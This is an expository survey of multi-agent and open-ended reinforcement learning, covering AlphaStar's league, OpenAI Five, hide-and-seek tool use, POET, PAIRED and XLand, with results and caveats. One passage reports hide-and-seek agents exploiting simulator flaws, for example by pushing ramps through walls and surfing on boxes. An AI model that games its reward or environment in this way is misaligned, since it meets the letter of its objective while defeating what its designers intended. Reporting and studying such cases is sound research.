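A main exploiter becomes less useful once the main agents learn to defend the weakness it found. Vinyals and colleagues reset exploiters to the network trained on human games to encourage variety. The reset restores an exploiter's access to the wide range of strategies that people use, so its next attack may be quite different.

The resets depend on a lot of computing power. Han, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent (2020) calculated in *TStarBot-X* that AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted about once a day on average, and its league exploiters about once every two days. In that time they could become competitive with main agents that had been training for weeks. When the Tencent team copied the league with far less hardware, the same amount of training between resets would have taken more than ten days. Shorter training periods produced exploiters that could hardly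 keep up with the main agent.

### Scale and results

DeepMind trained each of the 12 agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs, with 16,000 games running at once for each agent. The league produced almost 900 players. The researchers tested AlphaStar on Battle.net under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map, as people do, and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player and co-author, considered these conditions fair.

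After 27 days of league training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.5% of players. After 44 days, it ranked above 99.8% and reached Grandmaster with all three races. Its ratings on Battle.net's scale were then 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. The 44-day version played only 30 games with each race, and its starting ratings were based on the 27-day version's results, so the gain over the last 17 days is less certain than the overall level.

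DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), reported that an earlier version of the system had won 5–0 against both TLO and Grzegorz Komincz, a leading Protoss player known as MaNa. That version had looser limits on its actions and could see everything near its own units and buildings without moving a camera. TLO was also playing Protoss instead of his usual race, Zerg. MaNa later beat a prototype that had to use the camera and had trained for only seven days.

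### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the method in a simplified set-up, with Protoss playing Protoss on one map for at most 10^10 training steps, about a twentieth of the number each main agent took in the full league. Unless an experiment required otherwise, the set-up used only main agents, which split their games equally between self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play. They rated the agents against a fixed set of test agents, on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts has 0 points.

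The main agents reached 1,540 Elo points when they trained alone, 1,693 with main exploiters, and 1,824 when league exploiters were added too. By the paper's conversion, the full gain of 284 points corresponds to a win rate of about 76%. The gain may overstate how much exploiters help against unfamiliar opponents, because the test agents included 20 early league exploiters from the full run. It could also come partly from more training games. Han and colleagues suspected that giving the main agent an equal number of extra self-play games might work about as well as adding league exploiters, but they did not test this.

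The researchers also varied how main agents chose their opponents:

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against any past version, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play and prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,540 | About 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play only | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | About 70% |

Plain self-play did almost as well as the mixed method by Elo, but on average over training, the agent lost more often than not to at least one of its own past versions. Elo ratings alone would not have revealed this forgetting. Agents trained with fictitious self-play forgot much less but rated almost 400 points lower, which is consistent with their having wasted games on weak opponents.

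Human data made the largest difference of all:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the human-trained network | 1,020 |
| Also the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| Also the summaries of human strategies | 1,540 |

After 10^10 steps without human data, the agent ended up below "Very Easy", the game's easiest built-in bot, which rated 418. A longer run might have got further. When the agent started from imitation but nothing kept it close to human play afterwards, reinforcement learning added only 84 points to the rating that imitation alone had reached. In this experiment, playing against other learners produced large gains only when the agent also kept drawing on strategies that people had developed.

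### Whether the league went in circles

Vinyals and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium mixture of all the saved players at different points in training. The mixture consisted mostly of recent players. For example, player 40 entered it on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when it was completely dominated by newer players. If the league had been cycling, old players would have returned to the mixture when their strategies started to work again.

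They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, groups of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3 million cycles involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. The difference is partly because far more groups contain an exploiter. Han and colleagues estimate that each main agent contributed 86 saved players, which gives about 2.8 million groups of only main agents and about 118 million with an exploiter. On that estimate, about 2.5% of the groups with an exploiter formed cycles, compared with 0.007% of the groups of only main agents. One would expect this lower rate if the main agents were becoming better overall.

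Both results compare players within the league, so they are evidence of historical progress in Miconi's sense. They can't show whether a player is weak against a strategy that no player in the league used. The ratings against people are better evidence of wider progress. Vinyals and colleagues also trained 17 separate agents to follow chosen strategies, such as an early attack with cannons, and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better against these 17 as training continued, though both groups had learned by much the same method.

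AlphaStar's main exploiters performed worse later in training, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and also found that its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses. They thought the exploiters might be failing because it is hard to find a counter to a strong opponent by searching freely through so many strategies. If so, the main agents may still have had weaknesses that the exploiters missed.

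### How people beat AlphaStar

Games against people support Huang and colleagues' explanation. The researchers found that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar in its published games with unusual strategies such as the "cannon rush", in which a player builds cannons close to the opponent's base early in the game. AlphaStar rarely scouted well enough to respond. DeepMind's January post reports that cannon rushes were popular early in the first league, before later agents abandoned them as too risky. One of the outside agents used to test the final league played a cannon rush, but AlphaStar still lost to the strategy when people used it.

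Han and colleagues found another weakness in the published games. When an opponent's Drone, a Zerg worker, hid out of sight on AlphaStar's side of the map, AlphaStar tended to ignore it and then lost to an attack with workers and defensive structures. They also noticed that AlphaStar built only four types of fighting unit in all its Zerg-against-Zerg games. This might have been the best way to play that match-up, or the league might have explored too few alternatives.

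Vinyals and colleagues note that their anonymous matches did not directly measure what happens when one person plays AlphaStar many times and looks for its weaknesses. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon, suggests that repeated play can expose an agent's weaknesses. Its agent, trained by imitating human players and then by fictitious play, won games even against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players adapted and beat it after enough games in a row. Exploiters trained against the study's best agents won about 100% of their games, much as the attackers trained against KataGo had.

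### Later StarCraft agents

Much of the later work tried to keep a league varied with less computing power. Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's league with one main agent and four exploiters, but within five days the players had settled on a few types of unit. They then added some exploiters that started from networks trained on particular human strategies, and others that continued from earlier exploiters instead of starting again. Players in this league kept using a wider range of units. After 33 days of training, its main agent won four of five games against a human player in the Master division, which is below Grandmaster.

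Han and colleagues also saw that training against an exploiter can give the main agent a bad habit. One strong exploiter blocked the entrance to its base and then attacked from the air. For a time, the main agent built defences against aircraft whenever an opponent blocked its entrance, even before it had seen any aircraft. This worked against that exploiter but could waste resources against an opponent who blocked the entrance for another reason.

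*SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that used about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation and beat Grandmasters in test matches and top professionals in a live event. Huang and colleagues (2023) trained their agent, ROA-Star, with exploiters that concentrated on one strategy at a time. Some exploiters refined strategies with which the main agent already won often, and others practised strategies that it carried out poorly. The researchers also trained the agents to predict an opponent's hidden strategy and rewarded them for scouting that improved the prediction.

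ROA-Star then played repeated games against four professionals, which came closer to the test AlphaStar had not faced. It beat herO, the second-ranked Protoss player, 3–2, beat Cyan 12–8, and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. Huang and colleagues call ROA-Star superhuman, but it won 35 of the 65 games, and a player exactly as good as these professionals would do at least that well about 30% of the time. The totals also don't show whether the professionals won more often once they had learned how the program played.

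*Minimax Exploiter* (2023), which also builds on league training, cites a different approach used by DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. DeepNash changes the learning rule to steer the policy towards a Nash equilibrium. This addresses the cycling problem without giving members of a population different roles, though Stratego doesn't require real-time control of many units, as StarCraft does.

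More recent StarCraft research has used language models. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) tested language-model agents against the game's built-in bots, and *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) added matches between agents to rank them or train them through self-play. Human raters in *AVA* (2025) found an agent based on a vision-language model much more coherent and human-like than reinforcement learning agents, which they criticised for exploiting flaws in the game. The reinforcement learning agents had trained for only 5 million steps, and the ratings measured style, not strength. None of these results is comparable to AlphaStar's on Battle.net or ROA-Star's against professionals.

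### OpenAI Five without exploiters

OpenAI reached a similar level in Dota 2 with a much simpler choice of opponents. The game is played between two teams of five heroes, and players can again see only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which controlled each of its heroes with a copy of the same network. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, with no exploiters. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months.

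Each of the N past versions had a score q, and the system chose version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^q. A version's score fell by 0.01/(N·pᵢ) if the current agent beat it and stayed the same if the agent lost. Past versions that could still win therefore remained likely opponents, much as they do in prioritised fictitious self-play. Berner and colleagues added games against past versions so that the agent would not forget how to beat a wide variety of opponents.

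In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, Dota 2's main championship. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days to see whether creative opponents could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it a total of 42 times. OpenAI counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins, but without those games its win rate was still 99.0%.

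OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without several items that let a player control more than one unit. Hand-written rules decided which items it bought and in what order.

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five learned without human games. But its designers used their knowledge of Dota 2 to reward it for intermediate results such as gathering resources, and they varied the heroes, items and starting conditions to expose it to more situations. The designers therefore supplied some of the guidance and variety that AlphaStar got from human games and exploiters. In a smaller experiment that rewarded only winning, the agent still became much better than a hand-written bot that could beat beginners. The two projects differed in too many ways to show that exploiters would not have helped in Dota 2.

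OpenAI Five's progress eventually levelled off, but self-play could still produce a stronger agent. During training, the researchers had modified the program more than 20 times as the game and their own code changed. They later trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch with the final setup. After two months, and with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped the run. However, this win rate comes from games against a single opponent that had trained in much the same way.

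## Hide-and-seek: tool use learned from competition

OpenAI also used the training system behind OpenAI Five for a much simpler game, hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put simulated hiders and seekers in an arena with boxes and ramps. The agents got no reward for touching objects, but over hundreds of millions of games the hiders learned to build shelters and the seekers learned to break into them. This is a clear example of an autocurriculum, because each team's new strategy gave the other team a new problem.

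### The arena and the reward

The game runs in a physics simulator, on a floor with randomly placed walls and rooms. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. Agents can move, turn, grab a nearby object in front of them, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Instead of camera images, agents receive the positions and speeds of objects and other agents that are within a 135-degree cone in front of them and not blocked from view.

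A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, the preparation phase, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. Nobody scores during this phase. At each later step, the hiders get 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if any is seen, and the seekers get the opposite. Hiders who stay hidden throughout therefore score 144, and hiders who are seen in half of these steps score zero. The only other reward term is a penalty for going too far outside the play area.

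One neural network controlled every agent on both teams. Baker and colleagues describe no exploiters or archive of past opponents, so the training setup was close to the simplest form of self-play.

### Six strategies

| Strategy | Games played when it appeared | What it countered |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training | – |
| Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | About 25 million | Chasing |
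| Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million | Shelters |
| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | About 110 million | Ramps |
| Seekers ride on top of a box to the shelter ("box surfing") | About 380 million | Locked ramps |
| Hiders lock all the spare boxes before building the shelter | 458 million | Box surfing |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which also gives a slightly later figure for box surfing, almost 390 million games.

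Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, because the seekers then seemed to have no tools left. For about 270 million games, no new strategy appeared. Then the seekers began dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp and stepping onto the box. In this simulator, an agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it. A seeker can therefore grab the box beneath it, ride it to the shelter and drop in.

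Besides box surfing, the agents found other uses of the physics that the designers had not foreseen. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way* that the first version of the arena had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a movable wall and back away forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The designers stopped this by adding outer walls and the penalty for leaving. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made the simulator let it through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach. In a variant where hiders had to guard food, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and trapped them there with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a fort around the food.

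### The effect of batch size and variety

Progress through the stages depended on how much experience went into each update of the network. With the standard batch of 64,000 pieces of play, each ten steps long, agents reached the ramp defence after 132 million games and 34 hours, somewhat later than the rounded figures above. Halving the batch barely changed the number of games needed, but training took longer. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, according to OpenAI, agents never reached the ramp defence in the number of games allotted. The rules and the method of choosing opponents were the same, so self-play can stall because of the learning settings rather than the game.

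The full sequence of six stages also depended on variety that the designers had built into the arena. All six appeared even with one agent per team and seven boxes of fixed shape, as long as the walls and starting positions changed from game to game. Without walls, training produced four stages if everything else still varied. With one agent per team and no walls, it produced only two, and in most of these runs the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields.

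### Curiosity instead of opponents

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the same kind of world but replaced the hide-and-seek reward with one for reaching unfamiliar states, a method known as intrinsic motivation. In the simplest version, the program counts visits to each state and gives a reward of 0.1/√N on the Nth visit, so the reward falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

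The results depended on how a state was defined. When a state included only the positions of boxes on the floor, agents moved around the arena and pushed boxes a great deal. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe, they moved boxes much less. A likely reason is that almost any small movement then produced a new state, so agents could earn the reward without doing anything elaborate. A second method, which rewards an agent when a network fails to predict the features of what the agent sees, did slightly better than counting states that included everything the agents could observe.

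None of these agents settled on behaviour like shelter building, and OpenAI described their handling of objects as seemingly undirected. Baker and colleagues concluded that curiosity rewards need a person to pick out the interesting features of a complex world, while competition does not. The comparison is some evidence that rivals lead to behaviour people recognise as useful, but it doesn't show that the rivals had to keep learning, because the two groups pursued different rewards. Training hiders against seekers that never improved would have tested more directly whether continued learning was necessary.

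### Transfer tests

Researchers can't tell from rewards within the game whether both teams are improving, so Baker and colleagues gave their agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They trained hide-and-seek agents further on these tasks and compared them with curiosity-driven agents that were also trained further and with agents trained from scratch.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Hide-and-seek agents |
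|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than curiosity-driven agents |
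| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower |

The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents' skills were entangled, meaning that the network had learned to build shelters as part of hide-and-seek and could not easily separate the skill from the game. They also conjecture that the three better results came from reusing the network's learned representations of objects and places, which is easier than reusing a whole skill.

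The researchers also repeated the tests with agents saved at each of the six stages. On lock and return, performance rose at every stage, and last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. On the two building tasks, later agents did no better overall than those from the first stage, which had never used a tool. First-stage agents did extremely well at object counting, but later agents lost the ability. Training through the six stages therefore improved memory and navigation on unfamiliar tasks, but not building, the skill that seemed to advance most in the game.

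Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems on the spot. The building tests suggest that it fits them to one niche. But the trained agents coped with small changes to hide-and-seek itself. The hiders' score fell only gradually when the researchers added a third or fourth ramp, or up to three more hiders.

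### Why the sequence ended at six

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the arena allows a limited range of strategies and that agents would probably not get beyond the sixth stage, but they had made a similar judgement about the fourth. The experiments with less varied environments show that a simpler world produces a shorter sequence of strategies, but this doesn't mean that agents had found every strategy in the standard one.

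One possible explanation is that the last strategy is a stable defence. The seekers' two breakthroughs both used movable objects, and once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have nothing left to move. But the hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered this defence. Baker and colleagues think teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes than single hiders. So box surfing probably still worked against small teams, and the contest may have ended because the hiders could do no more in 96 steps.

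Another strategy may also have existed but would have taken much longer to find. Box surfing requires a long series of actions that bring no reward until the end, and it took more than twice as many games to appear as the first four stages together. Researchers later froze KataGo and trained new opponents against it, but Baker and colleagues did not do this with the final hiders, so nobody knows how exploitable the last defence was.

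Adding to the game did not always lengthen the sequence of stages. When hiders could also earn points by eating food while hidden, play went through four stages, ending again with the ramp defence. In another version, the food kept reappearing at new places within a central square. Hiders learned to build a fort around the square when its sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, but when the sides were a quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

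### Earlier contests between simulated bodies

Karl Sims ran physical contests of this kind in 1994, between block creatures like those in Miconi and Channon's study. The creatures had eight seconds to gain control of a cube. Evolution shaped both their bodies and the circuits that moved them. Some creatures pinned down their opponents, and others covered the cube or swept it aside with one arm and caught it with another. In some runs the lead changed many times, but in one a species never countered its rival's early success. Sims had no overall measure of success and judged the results by eye. Outtakes shown with Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* include unexpected ways of cheating, much like the hiders' trick with the ramps.

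In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) kept the bodies fixed and trained neural networks to control them. Four-legged and humanoid agents wrestled, raced past each other, and took or defended penalty kicks. For roughly the first 10–15% of training, the agents also earned rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, since an agent that can't stand will almost never win by chance. After that, they earned rewards only for the result of the contest. They learned to duck under a blocker's arm and to feint before a kick, although they received no specific reward for either.

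Bansal and colleagues trained humanoid wrestlers against versions from different parts of the opponents' training history, then matched the wrestlers against one another. Wrestlers that had faced only the latest version won 25% of their matches on average, while those that had faced versions from the second half of the history won 63%. Agents that trained for a long time against a single learning opponent adapted too closely to it, and their win rates rose and fell as each side changed its strategy. Training three policies together made the best humanoid policy more robust but had little effect on the four-legged agents.

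Bansal and colleagues also tested a wrestling agent without an opponent. They pushed it with simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and counted the steps before it fell. In the weakest wind it stood for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained to walk without an opponent. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. This is a clearer success than the hide-and-seek building tests, but balance is also closer to what wrestling trains, and the comparison agent had not been trained to resist pushes.

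### Hide-and-seek with pretrained agents

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained model. One hider prepares the scene, then one seeker takes over. The agents see only first-person images, which a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry, and they act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews its attempts and adds written lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. The model's weights need not change between rounds. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (about 20 games), and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (about 50 games).

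In the 2019 experiment, the same steps took about 25 million and 100 million games. But those agents started from random weights, while a pretrained model has already learned what walls and ramps are for. Chi and colleagues therefore warn against using these numbers to compare learning efficiency directly. Their agents had to learn to carry out a familiar idea, for example by moving a ramp closer to a wall after a jump fell short. The paper does not report agents locking ramps away or surfing on boxes, so it reproduces only part of the original sequence.

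It is also unclear how much the agents' progress depended on having a rival. Chi and colleagues used the same procedure in four worlds without competition, for four rounds each. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 to 41 seconds. An agent driving a wheel loader scored 30 out of 100 in the first round, 0 in the second and 90.9 in the fourth. Each result comes from a single attempt, but the agents could evidently improve by reviewing their own mistakes without a rival.

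## POET and XLand: environments that change with the learner

In hide-and-seek, the agents adapted to each other, but the arena never contained anything beyond boxes, ramps and walls. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) at Uber AI Labs tried to remove this kind of limit with Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an algorithm that generates new obstacle courses while it trains simulated walkers to cross them. They argued that no amount of competition over a fixed task, such as winning at Go, would produce an intelligence that could also write poetry or invent mathematics.

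### How POET works

The walker is two-dimensional and has two legs, with a motor at each hip and knee. A small neural network controls the motors, using 10 distance readings and 14 measurements of the body's position and movement. The walker earns reward for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting and for using its motors, and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a terrain by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

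POET begins with flat ground and a network with random weights. It builds up a collection of terrains, each with its own walker, and repeats three operations:

1. **Mutation.** Once a walker scores 200 on its terrain, POET can copy the terrain with random changes, such as higher stumps, wider gaps or rougher ground. It keeps a copy only if a walker that has not yet trained there scores between 50 and 300, which excludes terrains that are too hard or too easy. Among those that pass, it prefers the ones least like earlier terrains. When the collection is full, the oldest terrain drops out.
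2. **Training.** POET tests 512 slightly altered versions of each walker's network on its terrain, then moves the network's weights towards the versions that scored best.
3. **Transfer.** At regular intervals, POET tries each walker on the other terrains. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The limits on difficulty guard against disengagement, a common failure in coevolution. POET also doesn't reward terrains for defeating walkers, whereas Hillis rewarded his parasites for every network they defeated.

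Transfer between environments can help a walker replace a poor gait with a better one. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to move forward in a crouch. POET then created a version of the terrain with small stumps, and the copy of the walker that trained there learned to stand up and jump over them. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this upright walker back to the flat ground, where it replaced the original. After further training it scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker given the same computation. The crouching walker did not really improve in 3,000 iterations when it trained on flat ground alone.

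### Training directly on the hardest terrains

Wang and colleagues took five difficult terrains that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from random weights, with the same learning method and five attempts per terrain. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The walkers had learned to stop before the first dangerous obstacle, because standing still lost fewer points than falling.

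A stronger control used a hand-designed curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually made the obstacles more like those of the target terrain, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. This often worked on the easiest group of targets but failed on the harder groups. In the hardest group, stumps reached at least 1.2 times the height used in a standard test for such walkers, gaps reached at least twice the width, and the ground was at least 4.5 times as rough. POET itself solved no terrains in this group when Wang and colleagues switched off transfer.

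These controls test the claim about adaptive challenges more directly than the hide-and-seek experiments did, because they changed the choice of terrains but kept the learning method the same. But the comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from terrains that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a terrain chosen in advance. They also gave the curriculum only as many training steps as POET had used on the direct line of terrains leading to the target, including transfers. POET had spent many more steps on other branches, and nobody could have known beforehand which branch would lead to a solution.

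### How long new terrains kept appearing

The first version of POET described each terrain with a few numbers, such as the maximum gap width, and each number had an upper limit. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these numbers with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add connections and nodes to this network, so terrains become more intricate over time.

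The researchers could no longer judge novelty by comparing gap widths, so they compared how walkers performed. POET runs all its current and archived walkers on a new terrain and ranks them. If the ranking differs greatly from those on earlier terrains, the terrain probably poses a new kind of problem. A walker that keeps one leg raised, for example, may come last on flat ground and first among high stumps.

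Wang and colleagues also introduced a measure of progress called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A terrain counts if it was neither too hard nor too easy for all the walkers produced so far, and some walker eventually solved it. In the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. In Enhanced POET, it was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. It rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations, which they attribute to harder terrains taking longer to solve.

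They repeated the earlier controls on 15 terrains from five runs and added a second learning algorithm. Direct training solved early terrains but none of the late ones, and a gradual curriculum also did far worse than POET on late terrains.

However, ANNECS measures what the whole collection of walkers can do. When Wang and colleagues tested walkers on the first 80 terrains of a run, they found no walker that could solve most of them. Walkers from later terrains often failed on earlier ones. The process kept producing new specialists but did not combine all their skills in a single walker.

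The learner can also limit the process. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller version of Enhanced POET. They found that ANNECS grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations when the walkers' networks had a fixed structure, but kept rising steadily when evolution could add nodes and connections. They thought the fixed networks had become too small for the terrains. But they ran each version only twice, the evolving networks used more computation, and the two versions used different learning methods. The most successful evolving networks generally had fewer nodes than the fixed ones, so size alone does not explain the result.

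### PAIRED: a designer rewarded for regret

POET needs hand-set score limits to reject impossible terrains. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced these limits with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, one network designs mazes, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The designer and the antagonist both receive the regret as their reward,

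regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is an agent's total reward in that maze, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. Regret here compares two agents, unlike the regret in the proofs about self-play. If the goal is walled off, both agents score zero and so does the designer. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.1, the designer earns 0.7. Since agents score more for reaching the goal quickly, the designer does best with the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve. In a labyrinth that none of the agents had trained on, PAIRED's protagonists reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained by a designer that only tried to make them fail, and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze the figures were 18%, zero and zero. PAIRED still has a blind spot, because a solvable maze that defeats both agents earns the designer nothing.

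### XLand

POET's walkers always had the same goal, to reach the other end of the course. DeepMind's XLand varied the goals as well as the environment. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated three-dimensional space in which a program generates the floor plan, places the objects, and gives each of up to three players a goal. Each player sees the world through a first-person camera and receives its own goal but not the others'.

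Goals combine simple relations: being near something, being on it, seeing it, holding it, or the opposite of any of these. For example, a player might have to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or see an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere. A game lasts 900 time steps, and the player scores 1 for each step in which its goal is met. Hide-and-seek needs only two goals, one to see the opponent and one not to be seen. Other combinations produce cooperative games and a physical form of rock-paper-scissors in which players pick up spheres of different colours.

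Stooke and colleagues calculated that about 200 possible relations, combined into goals with up to three options of three relations each, allow more than 10^37 different two-player games. A world of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10^16 floor plans. The agents trained on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

Most randomly generated tasks would have taught an agent little, so the training system tested each proposed task with the current agent and with a simple control policy. It kept tasks on which the agent rarely scored highly, the control policy did badly, and the agent was likely to beat the control policy. As the agents improved, different tasks passed this filter. The researchers trained several agents at once, adjusting the filter for each, and used finished agents as teachers and opponents for the next generation.

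To compare agents across such different games, the XLand researchers divided each score by an estimate of the best possible score, based on the equilibrium mixture of the agents trained so far. They recorded the score at every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent counted as better than another only if it scored at least as high at every percentile and higher at one or more. An agent that mastered 45% of the games and scored nothing on the rest would have a zero at each of these percentiles, although its average might look respectable.

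The main test used 1,678 pairs of worlds and games that the agents had not trained on, each with seven sets of co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks. The final agent scored above zero on all but a few tasks, which were also impossible for people. This breadth is impressive, but the standard is low, because an agent that met its goal for a single step out of 900 would pass. The co-players included one that never moved, one that acted at random, and agents trained on simpler versions of the games, but none chosen to expose the agent's weaknesses.

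Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek, and kept them out of training. The agent did well on several of these games without practice. About half an hour of further training on a new task (100 million steps) could greatly improve its score, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of XLand games did not produce such broadly capable agents, even though the distribution was enormous. Variety alone was not enough, and matching the tasks to the agent's current ability made a large difference. A filter did this matching, so the result supports adaptive tasks more than adaptive rivals.

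*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor, AdA (Adaptive Agent), which gets several trials at an unfamiliar task and uses its memory of earlier trials to do better in later ones. DeepMind compared it with people on 30 hand-written tasks that it had not trained on. Both improved with practice, and AdA's score rose on over 80% of the tasks. On most tasks it rose at least as steeply as people's scores, especially over the first few trials. The main comparison uses the median score across tasks, which would not reveal a complete failure on some of them.

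### A definition of open-endedness

POET and XLand were both presented as open-ended, but POET's count of solved terrains is hard to compare with XLand's percentiles. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) argue that superhuman AI will need this property and offer a general definition, under which a system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer.

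Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T of the sequence after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if something harder to predict always lies further ahead, meaning that for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always reduces the error, meaning that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

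A screen of random noise never shows the same picture twice, but it fails both criteria. Watching it longer does not help an observer predict the next picture, and if the observer knows the screen shows noise, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

AlphaGo Zero comes much closer to meeting the definition if each version of the program counts as a new product and the observer is a Go player. A player who had studied only its early games would probably have been surprised by the corner sequences it preferred later, and studying the games in between would have helped the player predict them. But nobody measured such an observer's prediction errors. The definition also requires new surprises without end, and a program that reached perfect play would eventually stop producing them.

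The original POET fits the definition only for about 20,000 iterations, after which it ran out of new terrains. Enhanced POET had not run out by 60,000. The ANNECS measure resembles the definition, with the walkers as the observer. It counts a terrain only if they cannot already cross it easily and one of them later learns to. A person watching the same run might lose interest much sooner, after seeing hundreds of hilly terrains.

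This dependence on the observer is the definition's main difficulty. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once someone has fixed the observer, and that researchers can then prove theorems about it and run experiments. They leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree, and the definition, as they read it, allows a system to be its own observer. They also warn that novelty and learnability do not guarantee coverage. KataGo, for example, could produce new and instructive games for years without learning to defend a ring of stones.

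### Environments from language models and world models

People could judge novelty and learnability, but Hughes and colleagues also suggest using language models. *OMNI* (2023) similarly chooses training tasks by asking a language model which of the learnable ones people would find interesting. In a world with endless possible tasks, an agent can keep making progress on trivial variations, so a system that selects only for learning progress may never move on to anything else. Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents whose tasks were drawn at random or selected by learning progress alone. The language model's judgement comes from human writing, so this gain depends on human knowledge, as AlphaStar's did.

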